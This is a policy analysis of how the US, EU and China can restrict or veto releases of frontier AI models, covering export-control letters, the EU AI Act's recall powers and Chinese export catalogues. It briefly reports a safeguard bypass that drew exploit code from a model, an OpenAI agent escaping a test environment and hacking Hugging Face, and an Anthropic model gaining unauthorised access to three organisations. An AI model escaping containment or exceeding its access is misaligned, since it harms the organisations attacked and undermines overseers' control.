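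On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on the letter, adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

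On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence, but the restrictions on Fable 5 remained. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms again. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The two sides disagree about why this happened. Both accept that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, speaking for the government's side, called the result a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company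 for dismissing the government's concerns. A person close to Anthropic replied that the first call gave no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic also disputed the danger. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order kept people from using Fable but left the ability that had worried the government available in other models. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses more harmless requests from programmers.

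Anthropic has given much more technical detail than the government, which has published no evidence to rebut it. But the company had a strong commercial interest in playing down the problem, and its comparison covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't rule out that someone would have found a more serious technique.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they did not have to approve the letter that imposed the licence requirement.

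### The "is informed" letter

Export rules normally apply to every company that sells a listed product, but an "is informed" letter lets the Bureau tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. If the Bureau learned that a shipment was about to leave for a weapons laboratory, it could stop the shipment that day with a letter, whereas a public rule would take months.

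The letter to Anthropic was much broader. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal provisions Lutnick cited. One concerns exports that serve military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, yet the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Six days after the letter, members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the second law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler's testimony about "is informed" letters in general does not settle that question.

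Lawyers also doubted that using a hosted model counts as an export. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but someone who uses Fable gets answers without receiving the weights. The Bureau had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered remote access.

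The government could have replied that a foreign company could use a hosted model's answers to train its own, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also count as controlled technology themselves. However, Lutnick's order applied to the whole model, not just dangerous answers. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the department withdrew the controls a week later.

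Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export control law, because they are the technology itself. The administration therefore used its power where its legal case was weakest, and it would have a stronger argument for stopping a developer from publishing weights than it had against Anthropic.

### The August framework

On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its framework for carrying out the June order. It did not publish the document, and most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but that it does not clearly define either condition. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a secure environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several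 parts of government would take part in the review.

The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after their release. The administration could defend this choice by arguing that reviews of closed models would give the early warning about open ones that NTIA had hoped for in 2024.

But a review of a closed model may not reveal how dangerous an open one would be. Officials might clear a hosted model because its filters block requests for help with hacking and its developer can ban suspicious users. Six months later, another company could publish the weights of an equally capable model, which anyone could run without those protections. The government would have spent up to a month examining the safer model, but the framework would not provide for a review of the other. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds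 that the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, since they would avoid the wait.

Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they might later extend the framework to open-weight models. Critics objected more to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "we can’t have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The risk that a published test could show attackers what to look for may justify keeping the hacking tests classified, but it does not explain why the government should conceal who reviews a model, what happens if the reviewers object, or whether a developer can respond.

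### The September accord and its auditors

The next agreement also left out open weights. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding" and it refers to possible future laws or regulations.

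In December the White House announced dates for these promises. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. None of these commitments specifically addresses open weights. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

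An auditor could still affect a weight release. If the auditor for Nvidia, which publishes open weights, found that nobody had tested a new model with its safeguards removed, the board committee might delay the release. But the auditor could not impose a delay, and the accord gives the government no power to impose one. Amazon, which makes the open-weight model Ergo, is not among the six signatories. There is no public sign that the administration has extended the August framework to open weights since then.

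### Export controls and published weights

Export control law treats a developer's private model weights as technology, so the government can require a licence to send them abroad or share them with a foreign employee. Once the developer makes the weights available to the public without restricting further distribution, the export regulations generally consider them "published" and no longer cover them.

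This exclusion already existed when the Biden administration tried to control weights directly. In January 2025 it issued a rule covering the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As *The Open Weight Paradox* explains, the rule did not control the weights of any published model, so it restricted the transfer of secret weights but not their publication. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

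It is less clear whether the government could use export law to stop a developer from publishing weights. An "is informed" letter could require a licence before foreigners received the weights, and a public download page would give them to foreigners at once. The developer could reply that posting the weights publicly takes them outside the regulations. No court has decided how the exclusion applies here. A court would also have to consider the First Amendment, since the *Bernstein* case on encryption software also arose from an export licence requirement.

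The Commerce Department could try to close this gap by changing its regulations, as it has done for guns. Since 2020 it has controlled certain computer files for making firearms even when someone posts them online. A similar exception for dangerous weights would give the government a clearer legal basis for acting before publication. It would also look much more like a licensing system, which the June order says it does not authorise, and it would apply to every developer instead of one company named in a private letter.

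Once a model's weights are published, the government loses most of its control over who uses the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only if they target the right chokepoints, such as hardware. A government can restrict who buys advanced chips even if it cannot restrict who downloads a file. Small models and rented chips largely escape this control.

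The developer is a second chokepoint. The government can put a foreign company on the Entity List, which restricts the company's access to American technology. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies. A listing could make a company's next model harder to train, but it would not remove copies of models already released.

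### Whether a company could publish without consent

After the Fable case, some commentators concluded that no American company could now publish the weights of a frontier model without the White House's consent. No company appears to have tried. The firms with the best models have good commercial reasons to keep the weights private, and Ergo is too far behind the best closed models for its release to test the claim.

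Kessler's testimony gives the claim some support. He said that companies that do not follow the voluntary process now know that the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI seems to have taken the risk seriously. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to government-approved partners, after a request from the administration. A company that depends on government contracts, or expects to need the government's goodwill for its next launch, might well comply before anyone tested the law in court.

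However, the claim overstates the government's legal power. No rule requires consent, and the framework leaves out open models. Officials could send a company a letter imposing a licence requirement, but they would have to learn of the planned release in time. If the company told them on Monday that it would upload its best model on Friday, they could send the letter on Wednesday. If it told nobody, the letter might not arrive until the following Monday, and the government might struggle to punish the company for ignoring a requirement it had not yet received.

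The White House therefore has something closer to an uncertain veto than a power of approval. The veto would probably be effective against a large American company that announced its plans and wanted to stay on good terms with the government, but much less effective against a small company that moved quickly or one willing to fight in court.

### Speed, reasons and appeal

The Fable case shows that officials can act much faster under existing powers than Congress can legislate. The letter reached Anthropic three days after the launch, which was soon enough to stop nearly all further use because the model was hosted. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the letter would have come too late to stop people from downloading and sharing them.

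Acting quickly also made it easier to act without giving reasons. Lutnick's letter gave developers no way to tell how serious a weakness must be before the government intervenes. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new frontier models, because no company can make safeguards that nobody will ever bypass. That standard would also require officials to object to every sufficiently capable open release.

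Anthropic got the restrictions on its models lifted by negotiating rather than through an appeal. According to DW, Lutnick lifted them after the company agreed to look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work with the government's testers, and computing power for the testers' research. Some of these commitments may improve safety, and Anthropic said that many built on work it was already doing. But the government obtained them while two of the company's main products were offline, and no law determined what the government could ask for in return for lifting the restrictions.

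Going to court instead would have been difficult. The 2018 export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the statute that ordinarily lets people challenge federal agencies. A developer can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, but it would be harder to win by arguing only that they weighed the evidence badly. Eighteen days was also very little time for a lawsuit. A developer blocked from publishing weights could tolerate a longer wait than one losing customers every day, though rivals might overtake its model in the meantime.

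Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained to Kessler that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules for everyone. When a Republican made a similar point, Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. Kessler was partly right, because a detailed rule can be out of date before it takes effect. But a published standard with a short deadline for review would still let the government act quickly, and Anthropic itself wanted the process set out in law.

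### The suspicion of favouritism

Many observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The company had been fighting the Pentagon for months over limits on military use of its models, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the export controls. The government reportedly had no plans to impose them on other models with comparable hacking abilities. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, criticised the government for using a tool designed for foreign adversaries against a company already in litigation with the administration.

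Other evidence suggests that the administration was not acting only out of hostility to Anthropic. Amazon, whose researchers found the weakness, is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its own launch two weeks later, and it removed the restrictions on Anthropic within three weeks. Officials may have had a real security concern and also disliked the company. Without a published reason or standard, nobody outside the government can tell how much each mattered.

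Political favour can also lead a government not to restrict a model. Mitchell reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump, Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary in the week before officials presented the August framework. The framework exempted open models, and Nvidia stands to gain from their spread. The exemption also fits the policy Trump announced a year earlier, so the meeting may have made no difference. But the government has not published the framework or its reasons for the exemption, and the people who would bear the risk of an open release had no comparable meeting.

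## What the EU AI Office can do about an open-weight model

The European Union's AI Act regulates the most capable AI models, both open-weight and hosted. It requires no licence before release, unlike EU law on genetically modified organisms, which requires approval first. A developer decides for itself whether to publish a model's weights, but it has legal duties towards the public. The European Commission, through its AI Office, can investigate the model and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it, which gives the Commission something close to a veto.

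The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. They did not change the articles that define the most capable models, set their developers' duties, and give the Commission its powers over them.

### Which models the strictest rules cover

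The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold.

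Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights count in the estimate. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). If Moonshot trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the model would cross the threshold even if it used just 3% of its weights for each token. Outsiders often have to guess these figures, so the system relies on developers to report them.

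Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice can arrive months before a release. Recital 112 says early notice is especially important for open-source models, because the rules may be harder to apply after the release.

The developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers the model's abilities, size and reach, among other things. One measure of reach is whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This measure suits hosted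 models better, because nobody has to register with a developer to use a copy of its weights. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

### Why an open-source licence does not exempt them

Article 53 excuses open-source developers from some of the Act's paperwork. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists the conditions: a free and open-source licence, no charge for the model, and public access to its weights, architecture and usage information. This exemption makes sense for ordinary models because publishing one already gives other companies much of what the paperwork would contain.

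The open-source exemption excludes models with systemic risk, however, because openness does not make a dangerous model less useful to an attacker. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers of such models, including open-source ones, must notify the Commission and take steps to make the models safe and secure.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. For a model at the threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so responsibility for such changes usually stays with the original developer, as it would have under California's SB 1047.

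### What the developer must do before release

Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to test it, including by attacking it as a malicious user would. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

Many developers meet these duties by following the EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission says developers that haven't signed it must report to the AI Office on how they intend to meet the duties. The Act originally let the Commission give a code general validity across the EU, but the Omnibus removed that option.

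Before release, a company that has signed the Code must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It sets criteria for acceptable risk, tests the model, and compares the results with those criteria. Outside evaluators usually test the model too. The company may put the model on the market only if it judges the risks acceptable, and by the time it does so, it must give the AI Office a Model Report that explains its reasoning. It can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it acts in good faith and provides an interim version.

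The release decision therefore belongs to the developer, which also writes the criteria and judges whether its model meets them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must divide four responsibilities among its own people: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is sound. This makes the internal committees described earlier more orderly but doesn't give anyone outside the company a vote on release.

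The timing of the Model Report suits hosted models, because a developer can still fix them after launch. With open weights, the AI Office may receive the report only on the day the files become public.

Two of the four duties also become much weaker once the weights are public. The Code's security requirements end then, because nobody needs to steal public weights. They also do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, which is a form of marginal-risk reasoning. Incident reporting becomes harder because the developer has no records from other people's machines. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) warned that some future incidents may fall outside the duty to report, even for hosted models.

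### The Commission's powers, from documents to fines

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models on the market before the duties began, such as Llama 3.1 405B, developers have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

| Article | Power | When the Commission can use it |
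|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | To check compliance; the request must give its purpose and a deadline |
| 90 | Act on an alert from the scientific panel | The panel suspects a concrete risk to the EU, or a systemic-risk model that has escaped classification |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to it | The documents are insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risk |
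| 93 | Request compliance or safety measures, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules or refused a request, on purpose or through negligence |

The scientific panel's experts must be independent of AI developers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It can issue an alert and supply experts for an evaluation, but it cannot stop a release.

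Article 93 is the nearest thing to a veto. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows requests for risk-reducing measures only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. It attaches no such condition to requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the Commission could arguably ask a developer to hold back weights before the Commission has finished its own tests. The developer has a right to respond first and normally gets at least ten working days to do so, though officials can shorten or skip this step in an urgent case. Officials can also begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the developer may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

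The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers, including the power to enter business premises, question staff and impose daily penalties. The Office can use these powers over AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, but not over model weights that the company publishes without a product.

### A release from outside the EU

Suppose a company outside the EU, with annual turnover of €100 million, plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and post the weights on a public website. The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

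Before the release, the company should notify the Commission and appoint a representative in the EU. The AI Office could then ask for test results, including those from tests with the safeguards removed. If the answers were inadequate, it could ask to evaluate the model. If the model proved able to break into corporate networks, the Commission could ask the company not to publish it. The Commission could prevent the harm completely only before the release.

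The Commission's legal position is also least certain before release. A company that has put nothing on the EU market could argue that the Act does not yet apply to it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argued that even models never released publicly may fall under the Act. The EU's courts have not settled the question. A company that ignores the notification duty might also release a model before the AI Office hears of it.

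The company's position is much clearer on the day of the release. The Act counts free distribution as supplying the market if it is part of a commercial activity, and the Commission's guidelines treat uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. The company could try to avoid this with a licence that clearly excludes the EU, much as Meta withheld rights to Llama 4 from companies and individuals based there. The exclusion would not stop anyone in Europe from downloading the model, and under the guidelines, a business that then built it into a product for Europeans could take on the developer's duties in the company's place.

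The AI Office could ask for the Model Report and urge the company to take down the download page. If officials gave the company the usual ten working days to respond, people would have two weeks to copy the files. Article 93 requests go to the developer, so the Office would have to persuade the website hosting the files to remove them, or find another law that required it to.

A month later, the Office could test the model without anyone's permission because it could download the weights like everyone else, an advantage it would not have with a hosted model. The Office would still need the company's records of how it trained the model and what it knew about the danger. If the tests showed a serious risk, the Commission could request a recall.

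The Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it returned, taking it out of service or disabling its use. To recall a model with published weights, the company could delete its own copies from public sites, switch off any hosted version, end the licence, and ask known users to stop. This would work best on the users who pose the least danger. A European bank would probably comply, but a criminal with a copy on a private server would not, and neither the company nor the Commission could find every copy.

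The Commission could also fine the company. Its turnover is small enough that 3% is only €3 million, so the €15 million limit would apply, and a fine of that size might make the company more careful next time. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

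*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier reminded the public that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". His comment followed incidents involving OpenAI's agents, one of which had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

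The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about these cases after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission sent more questions, including how the companies had changed their safety practices. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Commission's power over weights that a company has not yet published is similarly uncertain.

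All of this concerned hosted models or developers in general. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*), six days before the Commission's powers took effect. Developers' duties had already begun, so the Commission could still have investigated the release. The Commission did not name the companies it contacted in August, so Moonshot may have received a request, but there is no public sign of any action over Kimi K3.

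One new EU rule does bear directly on open releases. Since 2 December, the Act has banned AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if that is their purpose or if they lack reasonable safeguards against it. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) add that if people get around the safeguards, the developer must correct them as far as is reasonable given how it distributed the system, and they cite open-source release as an example. An open-source developer may therefore have to do less after release, which makes the safeguards it builds in beforehand more important.

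### Too weak or too strict

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Omnibus includes a promise of "adequate resources" for the AI Office but no figure, and it leaves the money to the normal budget process. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be particularly valuable for open weights because an employee can report a planned release that the company has not disclosed.

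Critics who want stricter enforcement doubt that this is enough. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. In November, three civil society groups, two members of the Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders, asking them to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and asked that the EU be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

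Some companies have objected that the rules are too demanding. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk uses but not those for general-purpose models.

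The companies are right that a developer cannot know in advance whether the Commission will accept its criteria for publishing weights, and the Commission has not yet ruled publicly on an open-weight model. But relying on the developer's self-assessment is the more serious problem when a release is irreversible. The EU could reduce this problem without introducing licences by requiring developers to submit the Model Report 30 days before releasing the weights. The developer would still make the decision, and the AI Office would have a month to object. The delay would achieve little unless the Office had enough staff to read the report and test the model in that time.

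## Chinese developers and the reach of national authority

The strongest open weights come from China, so a law that bound only American or European developers would leave Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai free to publish. Even a law that claimed to cover them would work unevenly, because a government can usually enforce its laws only against people, property and business within its own borders. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, would have more to lose by ignoring a US law than a startup such as Moonshot.

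CFG, a European think tank, reports that Chinese models, specifically DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen series, dominate the use of open-weight models worldwide.

### Kimi K3 and the American response

Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* describes Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, as the largest open-weight model ever released. The model narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to first place on a public leaderboard for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It also beat two other American models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on several tests of coding and agent work, at roughly 40% lower cost.

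*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) cites a joint assessment by American and British government testers that found Kimi K3 significantly behind in offensive hacking. The immediate threat to American companies was therefore more from competition than from criminal hacking.

The Trump administration had already considered several responses, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. In 2025, officials considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department weighed putting Chinese developers on the Entity List or restricting their models as a supply-chain risk, and two security agencies considered an advisory discouraging their use. The harshest of these options would have nearly banned American companies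 from using Chinese open models. In August, the administration had still not settled on an approach.

Anthropic argued in July that a ban on business use would not address the danger it feared most, an authoritarian government using AI for military superiority or repression. The most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese developer trained in secret and gave only to the army, and no rule about releasing weights would affect it.

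### Who decides in China

The leaders of Chinese AI companies usually decide whether to publish a model, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so. Webster points out that DeepSeek's sudden fame in January 2025 showed other startups how an open release could attract investors and talented staff. Chinese companies also have too few advanced chips to serve large numbers of users while training their next models. Publishing the weights lets customers run the models on their own hardware. American chip controls may therefore have encouraged some of the releases that now worry US officials.

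China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a company to complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the Chinese public a chatbot or similar service that could influence opinion. The rules concern services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't clearly apply to a company that only posts weights for others to download. They can still affect published weights, because a developer that also wants to run a chatbot in China has to train its model to avoid forbidden political topics, and the effects of that training remain in the weights it posts.

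The government also seems able to block a release without a specific rule, though it has not visibly blocked any. Webster argues that it could stop a Chinese company from releasing weights by legal or other means, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The inference is reasonable, but officials may have tolerated some releases without examining them closely.

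President Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July did not make clear when the government might use its authority over weight releases. Xi urged his audience to "encourage open source and openness", but the next of his four points concerned security and controllability, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Some observers took the remark about openness as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk. Webster concludes that the leadership wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

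Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead officials to restrict releases. People in China must pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance to reach a large audience online, and the strongest models can require hardware that costs millions of dollars. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seemed a more plausible trigger, and the government's next proposals did single out hacking.

### The October export controls

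Chinese officials had been discussing restrictions since June. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks, led by the Commerce Ministry, on options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says the ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that the options included barring public release. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* adds that people in the industry reportedly warned regulators about tighter controls.

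On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), also required companies to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, from that day until the revised catalogue takes effect. The public had until 15 November to comment on the draft.

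The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. According to a state-affiliated social media account quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), the draft would also ban the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

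Open releases get lenient treatment. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that a company making listed AI technology open source would qualify for measures such as an automatic licence, and in most cases could proceed as soon as it had filed. Technology that is already public would fall outside the controls; American export rules likewise exclude published weights. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through apps and programming interfaces, but installing one on servers abroad would fall under the controls.

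Even if the ministry granted licences automatically, it would learn of a release beforehand and could later withhold a licence. The same social media account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". This wording suggests that officials believe open releases require their permission. At least on paper, some Chinese developers must now involve their government before publishing weights, while American developers need not.

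It is less clear which models the controls would cover. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available to download around the time the draft appeared. The model was trained to find security flaws, which is close to what the draft would restrict. The controls would not cover GLM-5.3 itself, because its weights are already public, but Z.ai might need a licence for its successor. If officials classified the successor as technology for generating malicious code, the export ban would apply, and an automatic licence would presumably be unavailable.

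In its October commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models. "Potential" is the right word because Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after the registration requirement had begun.

Even if Beijing becomes stricter, its officials will decide mainly on China's behalf. The ministry's spokesperson mentioned the common security of humanity, but also the protection of China's infrastructure, defence industry and government systems. A hospital in Manila could be harmed by a Chinese model release and would have no way to make the ministry consider its interests.

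### What other governments can do about published weights

Once a Chinese company publishes a model, another government can restrict its use, press websites to remove it, control the chips needed to run it, or punish the developer. Most of these measures work best on people who were unlikely to misuse the model.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on a malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on domestic use | Companies, public agencies and law-abiding residents | Little; the user can run a private copy |
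| Pressure on hosting sites | Websites within the government's reach | Some delay; the user can look for another copy |
| Chip controls | Chip sellers and, if the rules cover them, cloud companies | Makes large-scale use harder, but not the use of small models |
| Sanctions on the developer | The developer and companies that deal with it | None for models already public; may affect later ones |

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty (a country's control over the technology it depends on).

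A ban would first have to define a Chinese model. Suppose an American software company trains a Qwen model further on legal documents and sells the result under its own name. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the ban covers that product, and whether it still does after a second company retrains it. Inspectors might also struggle to prove where a modified model came from.

Governments find it much easier to block a hosted service than to stop people from using downloadable weights. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download DeepSeek's weights and run them without sending the company any data.

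If officials feared that a Chinese model wrote insecure code, they could still ban its domestic use to keep that code out of banks and power companies. The ban would not stop criminals from using the same model to attack those companies.

Websites that host models are a more useful target in the first hours after a release. The largest, Hugging Face, is an American company, so Congress could require it to remove dangerous models, subject to the First Amendment. That would stop some casual users, but others could still download the models from ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China, or get the files directly from other people.

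Chip controls have more effect on very large models. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, or 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few criminals own such equipment, but they could rent it. A government could require cloud companies to verify customers' identities and report suspicious use, although it would need other countries to do the same.

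Sanctions can make the next release less attractive. But an Entity List entry mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company, so it alone would not generally stop them from downloading the company's weights. A developer that lost foreign customers would also have less reason to care what foreign governments want.

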